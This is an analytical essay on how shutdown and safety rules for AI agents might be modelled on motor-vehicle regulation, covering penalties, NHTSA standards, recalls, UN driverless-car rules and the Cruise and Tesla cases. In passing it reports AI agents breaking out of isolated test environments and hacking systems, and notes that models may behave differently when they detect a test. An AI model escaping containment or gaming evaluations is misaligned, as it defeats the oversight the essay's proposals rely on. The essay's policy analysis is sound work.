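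The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3%, a company with a turnover of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion. The American draft's higher penalty would take 105 days to reach that amount. The EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum would be a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing fast. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

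Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day in profit and the government orders it offline. If the developer refuses and pays the maximum penalty of $20 million a day, it still keeps $30 million a day. The draft partly deals with this by letting the secretary refer the case to the attorney general, who can ask a court to enforce the law. Defying a court is riskier for the developer than paying a predictable daily penalty.

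The penalty needed to deter a violation also depends on the chance of detection. If a company saves $10 million by neglecting its stop mechanism and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make the neglect unprofitable on average. A fine of $2 million a day would exceed that amount only if the violation lasted more than 50 days. Frequent drills would make detection more likely, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

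The draft also exempts minor violations, and technical defects that lead to them, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This encourages companies to look for faults and repair them, but it could also weaken the law considerably. A company that never tests its stop may discover a defect only when the stop fails in an emergency. If it repairs the defect within 30 days, it could argue that it never broke the law. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exemption to defects that a company finds through its own tests and reports to the secretary. The draft currently treats voluntary disclosure only as one factor in setting the penalty, along with the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and its past record.

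### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials have acted without waiting for penalties written for AI. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states told OpenAI it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company on 24 August. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, whereas the independent researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack worked on terms OpenAI had set.

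On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state claims that the company's inadequate safeguards broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, and it wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. The state alleges that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

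OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate.

The case depends on general laws, so the court would have to decide which safeguards were adequate without a stopping standard to measure them against. A judge could order specific measures, such as monitoring every test. Those measures would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably study them. In early December the lawsuit was still at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported.

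An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. By early December there was no public sign that the FTC had brought a case.

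## How motor vehicle safety rules became mandatory

Before 1966, American carmakers were in much the same position as AI developers today. Someone hurt by a badly designed car could sue, but courts had no general federal standard for what counted as a safe design. Carmakers decided for themselves which safety features to fit. Most official safety efforts focused on drivers, through licences, traffic policing and campaigns against carelessness.

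### From the driver to the car

Research gradually weakened the idea that safety depended mainly on the driver. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 feet or more. They survived because whatever they landed on gave way and spread the force over more distance and time. He later started a project at Cornell University to study car crashes in the same way. In 1954 John Stapp, an American air force doctor, rode a rocket sled at more than 600 miles an hour and survived stopping in less than two seconds.

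A car crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and a moment later the occupant hits the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. A better interior and a seat belt could make the second collision survivable, whoever caused the first. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions similarly limits the damage from a bad command instead of relying on agents never to issue one.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He accused carmakers of putting style and cost before safety, starting with the suspension of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. The company hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The Corvair was Nader's most famous example but one of his weaker ones, since federal tests in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable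 cars. His wider argument, that a car's design affects who survives a crash, did not depend on the Corvair.

President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and researchers had spent more than 20 years studying how to prevent such deaths. Lawmakers considering AI agents have only a few incidents with limited damage and far less research to draw on.

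The Act required the government to write safety standards for new vehicles. *§ 30111. Standards* in the U.S. Code still requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and "be stated in objective terms". A practicable standard is one that carmakers can meet at a bearable cost. An objective standard lets a carmaker measure whether a car complies before selling it.

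### Certificates, recalls and approvals

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Transportation Department, now runs the system. All of it is binding law, and it works in stages:

1. NHTSA sets a standard for how a vehicle must perform, usually without specifying the technology.
2. The carmaker tests its design and certifies that the vehicle complies. This is self-certification, and the carmaker needs no permission before it starts selling.
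3. NHTSA buys some cars and tests them itself. Selling a car that does not comply is illegal.
4. NHTSA investigates possible defects, using complaints from drivers and reports from carmakers.
5. If a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a standard, the carmaker must tell the owners and fix the problem free of charge. NHTSA can order this recall if the company refuses.

A car can meet every standard and still have a defect that requires a recall, so recalls can deal with dangers that nobody thought of when writing the standards. The American AI bills include powers to stop an AI system, but no comparable duty to find a recurring fault and repair it for every customer. The EU's power to order the recall of a general-purpose AI model comes closer to such a duty.

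European countries use type approval for cars. A carmaker submits a new design to a national authority, which approves it based on official tests. The approval is valid throughout the European Union. The carmaker must also show that the cars it produces match the approved design.

Type approval can catch a fault before anyone drives the car, but a car may behave differently in a test than on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities had approved these cars. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

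An approval for an AI agent, like an audit, could be out of date within a day. Self-certification is better suited to frequent changes, but the authority needs a test it can run afterwards to check the maker's claim.

### Standard 208 and the crash-test dummy

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, on protecting people inside a car, shows how hard it can be to write such a test. The table follows the history given in the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) and continues it to the air bag mandate. "Passive" protection, such as an air bag, works without any action by the occupant.

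| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The first version required seat belts in all cars |
| 1969–72 | The government proposed passive protection, then made it compulsory for front seats from August 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress barred standards that relied on a device to stop a car from starting unless people wore belts |
| 1976 | The transportation secretary suspended the passive requirement because he expected public resistance |
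| 1977 | His successor restored it, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year |
| 1981 | A new administration cancelled it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was unlawful |
| 1984 | The government adopted a new version, phased in over four years from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress required front air bags, which all new cars had to have by the 1998 model year |

The government wanted passive protection because few people wore belts. In the early 1970s, about 20% to 30% of occupants used lap belts, and only 1% to 5% used lap and shoulder belts together, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). In the main test, a car carrying dummies hit a fixed barrier head-on at 30 miles an hour, and the forces measured on the dummies had to stay below set limits. The standard did not mention air bags, although the carmakers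 argued that nothing else was likely to pass.

Chrysler, Ford and other companies challenged the standard in court, arguing that the law did not allow NHTSA to require technology that was still under development. The court disagreed because that limit would have let carmakers decide how fast safety improved, as they had before Congress passed the Act to change this. NHTSA could not demand the impossible, but it could require companies to spend more on safety research than they wanted to.

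The carmakers also argued that the dummy made the test unreliable, and on this point the court agreed. It held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, demonstrate compliance decisively through a rational procedure, and rely on instrument readings instead of people's opinions. The dummy's specifications allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and were similarly loose about the chest and head. Two dummies that met the specifications could therefore give different results in the same car.

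NHTSA had promised not to penalise a carmaker if its test results differed from the agency's because of the dummies. The court called this assurance "illusory", since officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the difference. It also held that a manufacturer could not be required to develop an effective restraint without a test that gave consistent results.

The court upheld the policy of passive protection but declared the paragraph on the test dummy invalid and sent it back to NHTSA, as the Sixth Circuit explained in a later case brought by Ford. In 1973 NHTSA added a part on test dummies to the federal regulations and issued much more detailed specifications, according to a technical paper by Rhule.

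An objective test can still measure the wrong thing. The test dummy represented an average-sized man, and some air bags that passed the test later killed children and small adults by inflating too forcefully. In 1998 Congress ordered a new rule to reduce these risks, and NHTSA responded by adding tests and dummies of different sizes. A test of whether an AI agent stops has the same flaw if it leaves out the agent's subagents.

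### Why a mandatory rule is harder to drop

NHTSA cancelled the passive requirement in 1981 because of how carmakers planned to meet it, and did not claim that air bags had become ineffective. In 1977, it had expected carmakers to fit air bags in 60% of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest. By 1981, they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts were easy to permanently detach. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion without reliably increasing the use of restraints.

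Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for inadequately reasoned. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring air bags. Five also thought that it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because a belt that fastens itself stays in use until someone detaches it.

Under the ruling, an agency could still cancel a safety rule, but it had to examine the evidence and explain the change, just as it must when it makes a rule. Anthropic faced no such requirement in 2026 when it withdrew its pledge to pause. The company published its reasons, but no court could decide whether they were good enough or ask why the company had not chosen a narrower change.

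The protection is weaker against delay. Air bags became mandatory almost 30 years after they were first proposed. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, two years later than planned, to meet a standard for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's head said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A road safety group calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

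### The car that would not start

Standard 208 also led carmakers to build a stop into almost every new car, a rare example of such a measure. Between August 1973 and August 1975, they could install a seat-belt interlock instead of passive protection. The interlock prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. Most companies chose this option for their 1974 models.

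Drivers hated the seat belt interlock, which could keep a car from starting if a heavy shopping bag was on the passenger seat. In 1974 Congress prohibited any safety standard from requiring interlocks or continuous warning buzzers, or from accepting either as a way to comply.

The interlock had a clear trigger, acted before any damage and would probably have saved lives. It failed because it interrupted ordinary journeys to deal with a danger that most drivers did not take seriously. Companies may likewise disable a safety stop that often interrupts their agents' harmless work, even if it occasionally prevents a disaster.

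A similar device, the alcohol interlock, has lasted much longer among a smaller group of drivers. Many American states require people convicted of drunk driving to blow into one before their car will start. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) describes these devices as proven effective for this group. They inconvenience people who have already given a court a reason to restrict them, which is an argument for putting the most intrusive controls on AI agents after a suspicious event or a failed test.

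### Limits on hours and speed

The American government has limited truck drivers' hours since the 1930s. Under binding federal rules, a driver carrying goods may normally drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and may not drive beyond the 14th hour after starting work. In the European Union, where the rules are also binding, the usual limit is nine hours of driving a day, with a break of at least 45 minutes after four and a half hours.

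Most American trucks must have an electronic device that records driving time automatically. The device does not stop the truck when the driver reaches the legal limit, because that could leave a 40-tonne truck stopped on a highway. The driver has to find somewhere safe to park, and an inspector who finds a violation can order the driver to rest. The system depends on honest records, and a House bill in May 2026 proposed stricter checks on the companies that supply the devices, according to Truck News' *Draft of new highway bill includes key trucking safety measures*. The same bill would have exempted some livestock trucks from the hours limits altogether.

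Europe's rule on speed is less restrictive. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or maps to identify the speed limit and responds with a sound, a vibration or reduced power when the driver exceeds it. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator or switch it off, though it comes back on at the next start. This lets drivers overrule the system when it misreads a sign, but it also lets them speed deliberately.

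Europe also began requiring driver monitoring systems on new cars on 7 July 2026, according to *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026). These systems warn distracted drivers but do not have to stop the car.

### A mandate without a working test

A 2021 US law directs the transportation secretary to require that new passenger cars detect drunk or impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The system must be passive, so a driver would not need to blow into a tube. The rule was due in November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years.

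NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024, but by 24 October 2026 it had not formally proposed a rule, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column. The mandate therefore instructs the government to act but does not yet bind carmakers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the mandate's funding.

The main difficulty is accuracy. In its February report, NHTSA says it knows of no product on the market that detects drunk drivers both accurately and passively. Researchers at Virginia Tech told WSLS that the sensors have improved but are still not precise enough (*Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles*, 2026).

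The problem is the same as with rare misconduct by AI agents. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving. Suppose that each episode is one trip, every car has a detector, and the detector is right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers:

- It would correctly block about 127 million drunk trips and miss about 127,000.
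- It would wrongly block about 227 million sober trips.

It would stop nearly two sober drivers for every drunk one. NHTSA gives a lower total of millions to tens of millions of errors at this accuracy, but does not show its calculation.

Even so, the system might be worth having. NHTSA values the deaths from drunk driving in 2023 at about $165 billion. If the detector prevented all of them, it would do more good than harm as long as each wrongly blocked trip cost less than about $730, leaving aside the price of the equipment. That is more than most people would lose from a missed trip, though someone trying to reach a hospital might lose far more. These assumptions favor the detector, but the calculation suggests that an error rate can be too high to be politically acceptable even when the system's economic benefits exceed its costs.

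Opponents have focused on these individual cases. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who proposed removing the funding, described a mother whose car shuts down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. The law does not give the government or the police remote control of cars, though Massie and others call the technology a "kill switch".

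The safe response also depends on when the car detects alcohol. If it does so before moving, it can prevent the engine from starting. If it does so on a motorway, stopping in the lane could cause the crash it is meant to prevent, and NHTSA is still studying what the car should do in that case. NHTSA also has to write an objective test for detection systems, and has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. A camera that infers drunkenness from eye movements would need a different test, which does not yet exist.

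In 2021 Congress required a result that no one yet knew how to measure, and five years later carmakers still have no standard to comply with. A law that required AI developers to detect "dangerous intent" in their agents could be delayed for the same reason.

### How many lives the rules saved

In 1966, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). An estimated 36,640 people died that year. At the 1966 rate, the same amount of driving would have killed about 183,000. The rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, although winter rates are usually lower than full-year rates.

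The drop alone does not show what regulation achieved. The death rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, before any federal standards existed, and then rose slightly. Roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving have also improved since 1966.

NHTSA therefore estimates the effect of each technology separately. Its researchers compare what happens to people in crashes with and without a technology such as an air bag, and use the difference to calculate how many more would have died without it. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that these technologies prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

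Seat belts account for much of this. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports an earlier estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them (329,715) by seat belts. But few people wore belts until states began to require it in the 1980s, so some of the credit belongs to rules for drivers. Carmakers would also have installed some of the equipment without a federal standard. According to Jensen, NHTSA has acknowledged that no database could supply exact counts of lives saved. The 860,000 is best read as an estimate of the lives the technologies saved, with the standards responsible for a large but uncertain part.

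### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had not reduced total deaths. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new equipment. Peltzman used trends from before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, and the actual number was about the same. He attributed this to people taking more risks in safer cars. Some of his data showed fewer deaths among car occupants, offset by more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

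The argument is plausible, but drivers would have to change their behaviour a great deal to offset the benefit of safety equipment completely. Suppose new equipment, such as an air bag, halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by crashing 20% more often. The occupants' risk falls to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of its former level, so they are still 40% safer. Drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit. But pedestrians get no protection from an air bag, so their risk rises by the full 20%.

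Later research mostly finds that the offset is partial or too small to detect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that belt use across American states reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell overall. Peltzman was right that engineers' forecasts can overstate the benefit if they ignore behaviour, but the evidence does not support his claim that people cancel all of it.

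Companies could respond to a stop button for AI agents in the same way. A firm that trusts the button might let its invoice agent access the payroll or run unattended at weekends. The firm would bear some of the extra risk, but its suppliers and employees would also be exposed to it, like the pedestrians.

### How far the comparison holds

In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic likened future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are powerful and useful but can kill if badly designed or misused. He recommended safety tests before release. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued against the comparison a year later when he opposed California's SB 1047. He said a general-purpose model is more like an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a car or a bomb, and that lawmakers should regulate what people build with the motor.

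Ng's objection is strongest against rules for a model on its own. An agent with particular tools, permissions and instructions is closer to a finished car, and someone can test whether it stops. But several companies usually supply the parts. At PocketOS, one company made the model, another the coding agent and a third the database service, while PocketOS had stored the token. A carmaker certifies the whole vehicle, and AI law would need to specify who certifies the whole agent.

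Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation raises a more technical objection, that experts have not agreed on suitable performance standards for driverless vehicles or on how to test them (Reason, *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks*, 2026). He prefers the bill's approach, in which manufacturers of driverless trucks would make their own safety case. If objective standards are already difficult to set for a machine that only drives, they should be harder to set for an agent that can do almost any office task.

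The table compares what car regulators rely on with what exists for agents.

| Cars have | AI agents now | Could agents acquire it? |
|---|---|---|
| A test that instruments can score | For the speed of a stop, but not for whether conduct is dangerous | Yes for stops and blocked actions, with difficulty for conduct |
| Results that repeat | Often not for a single run | Yes, as a failure rate over many runs |
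| A count of exposure | No public total | Yes, from records that developers already keep |
| A reliable count of serious harm | Only scattered reports | Partly, if reporting is compulsory |
| A product that the maker can recall | Yes for hosted models, no for published weights | Not for copies already downloaded |

A rule could require, for example, that an agent take its last action no more than 60 seconds after a stop order, and compliance could be checked with a clock. Compliance with a rule that a model must not pose an "unreasonable risk" would depend on officials' opinions, so that rule would fail the test that the Sixth Circuit applied to the dummy.

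Repeatability is harder because the same model can respond differently to the same task. A regulator could use a pass rate, but the developer needs to know beforehand whether its system will pass. Suppose a standard allows a stop to fail 1% of the time, and the regulator checks this with the drill described earlier, which requires 299 successes in a row. A system that fails 0.5% of the time meets the standard, but its chance of passing is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. To pass 97% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.01%. The regulator would have to allow a few failures in a larger sample, or tell developers to build in a wide margin.

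Exposure, or how much a system is used, is easier to measure than it looks. Deaths per mile are useful for following trends even though a mile on an empty motorway is different from a mile past a school. Developers could similarly report how many tool calls agents make or how many hours they run, perhaps separating agents that only read from those that can spend money or delete data. Without such a total, a rise in incidents could mean that agents are becoming more dangerous or just more common. Harm from agents is harder to count than exposure, because a stolen password may go unnoticed for months, whereas police learn of road deaths.

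Recall is the one area where AI can be better than cars, because the developer of a hosted model can replace it for every customer in a day, while many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. But the repair itself is less certain for AI. Retraining a model to remove one unwanted behaviour may alter others, whereas a carmaker can replace a faulty brake hose without changing the rest of the car.

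A car cannot tell that it is in a crash test. Volkswagen had to write software to make its cars behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model may learn, without anyone intending it, to behave differently when tested. Regulators caught Volkswagen after researchers measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI agents will similarly need checks during normal work as well as in the laboratory.

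## How operating limits are enforced on automated vehicles

Governments already place binding operating limits on AI systems that drive cars. Some are built into the car and prevent it from driving itself in unsuitable conditions. Others are set in permits that officials can narrow or suspend.

### A car that checks its own limits

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further input from the driver. These are Level 3 systems, so someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it, not including the United States. A carmaker applies for type approval, and countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals.

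The driver can switch the system on only if all of these conditions hold:

- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.
- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over.
- The weather and the road are suitable.
- The system has passed its own checks and has no fault that affects safety.
- The data recorder is working.

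If one of these conditions stops holding, the car must normally respond by immediately asking the driver to take over. The last condition resembles the "no monitor, no run" rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack, except that a carmaker can't drop it.

The speed limit depends on how well the car can stop. The original regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the maximum has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Similarly, the company might raise the invoice agent's payment limit only once the bank can hold and cancel payments.

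### Ten seconds to take over

The table shows what happens at 130 km/h if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It assumes the car keeps a constant speed for the first ten seconds, although the regulation allows it to slow down.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and turns off any film or game on its screens | 0 m |
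| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the "minimum risk manoeuvre" and its hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. With a speed of v metres per second and braking of a, the total distance is

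d = 10v + v² / 2a

At 130 km/h, v is 36.1 m/s, so d is 361 + 163 = 524 metres. At 60 km/h, d is about 201 metres. For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be its own lane if it can't reach a safer place. The system then switches off, and the car must not move again until a person drives it. The driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine. This makes it hard to ignore a failed handover and carry on.

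The car also monitors the driver so that it can detect before an emergency that nobody is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over. A driver who falls asleep could travel for about 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

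That delay is acceptable because the car is still driving safely. If a severe fault makes this doubtful, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

### What the new UN rules ask for

Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved two broader texts for systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would enter into force in about a month. But the binding text, draft Regulation 185, cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July that it would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months.

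The other text is a non-binding template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems.

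Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* includes a session report in which Japan's representative says the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks.

A manufacturer might claim that its car always stops for a school bus with flashing lights. Its evidence could include thousands of simulated approaches, some track trials and records from public roads. The manufacturer would have to explain why these approaches represent what the car will meet in service, including a bus half hidden by a lorry. It would also have to show that the simulator is realistic enough to meet the rules' credibility criteria for virtual tests. An authority reviews the case and audits the choice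 of scenarios. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its performance and report significant safety events, which may show that the claim was wrong.

Regulation 185 would require a carmaker to get approval from an authority with no stake in the product, whereas OpenAI's own staff approve its safety cases for training.

The weakness of this approach is that no instrument can measure "competent and careful" driving, so two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. A fixed set of tests would be more objective, but it would miss situations nobody had thought to include.

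The new rules also cover cars that have nobody to hand over to. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a car whose automated function needs a "fallback user" must check that the person is ready before it hands over, while a car whose function does not need one must be able to reach a safe state by itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has its own binding standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

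### California's permits

California controls driverless cars through permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy them, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Both can attach operating limits to their permits. In June 2022 the commission allowed Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission removed the restriction on hours and allowed the service throughout the city.

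California's DMV adopted stricter rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles of driving, or 500,000 for autonomous heavy vehicles, which the state previously did not allow. The company must also prepare a safety case.

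Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to find common faults but too few to reveal much about rare ones. If a car has no accidents of a certain kind in n miles, the highest accident rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. For 50,000 miles, this is one accident every 16,700 miles. The death rate on American roads is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its cars were no worse. No company could drive that far before launch. Regulators therefore need to keep collecting data as the fleet grows, and the new rules require companies to report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars.

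Other changes deal with emergencies and traffic offences:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and none may enter until the incident is over.
- Police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. They have been able to do so since 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).
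- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may operate, when public safety requires it.

The emergency provisions also took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The power to close an area is probably the closest existing equivalent to the shutdown orders that lawmakers have proposed for AI models. It is much narrower, because it covers one area and lasts only as long as the incident. A local official can use it without proving that the cars have a fault.

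### Cruise and the second manoeuvre

The DMV had already tried a partial restriction on Cruise. On 18 August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. It then drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries.

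Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state, but here it caused more harm because the car had misidentified what happened. After a collision, a system should stay where it is and call a person unless it can confirm that nobody is underneath it. The same applies to an agent that tries to clean up after its own mistake, since it may delete records that staff need to repair the damage.

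Cruise then failed to tell officials plainly about the dragging. The DMV said the video Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the second manoeuvre from another agency. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October. A review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but were interrupted by connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

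On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. The company estimated that a similar collision with a serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at once every 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have had only a 0.5% chance of including such a collision.

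The penalties came later and were mostly for how Cruise had reported the collision. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The total was about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits did the company far more harm. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, but it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the collision was not the only reason.

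A regulator that can suspend a permit has more power over a company than one that can only fine it, but it still depends on the company for facts. If another agency had not told the DMV about the second manoeuvre, the DMV might have treated the case as a collision caused by a human driver. Developers of AI agents likewise hold nearly all the evidence about their own incidents, and a rule that punishes incidents more heavily than concealment would encourage them to hide them.

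### Tesla and a limit in the owner's manual

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. The owner's manual said its steering feature, Autosteer, was for motorways and other controlled-access roads. But for years drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including roads with junctions and crossing traffic.

In 2016, a driver died in Florida when his Tesla went under a lorry crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems like the Tesla's to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where they are suitable.

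Tesla's argument has some merit, because the driver is legally responsible and can see things that the car can't, but it depends on drivers paying attention and knowing the system's limits, and many did not. NHTSA examined 956 crashes and identified 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot's controls did not match what drivers expected the system to do.

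In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Autopilot-equipped cars it had sold in the United States, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access roads. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autosteer. The update did not restrict Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

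In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was enough, because updated cars were still crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot ran through the end of a road at a T-junction. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

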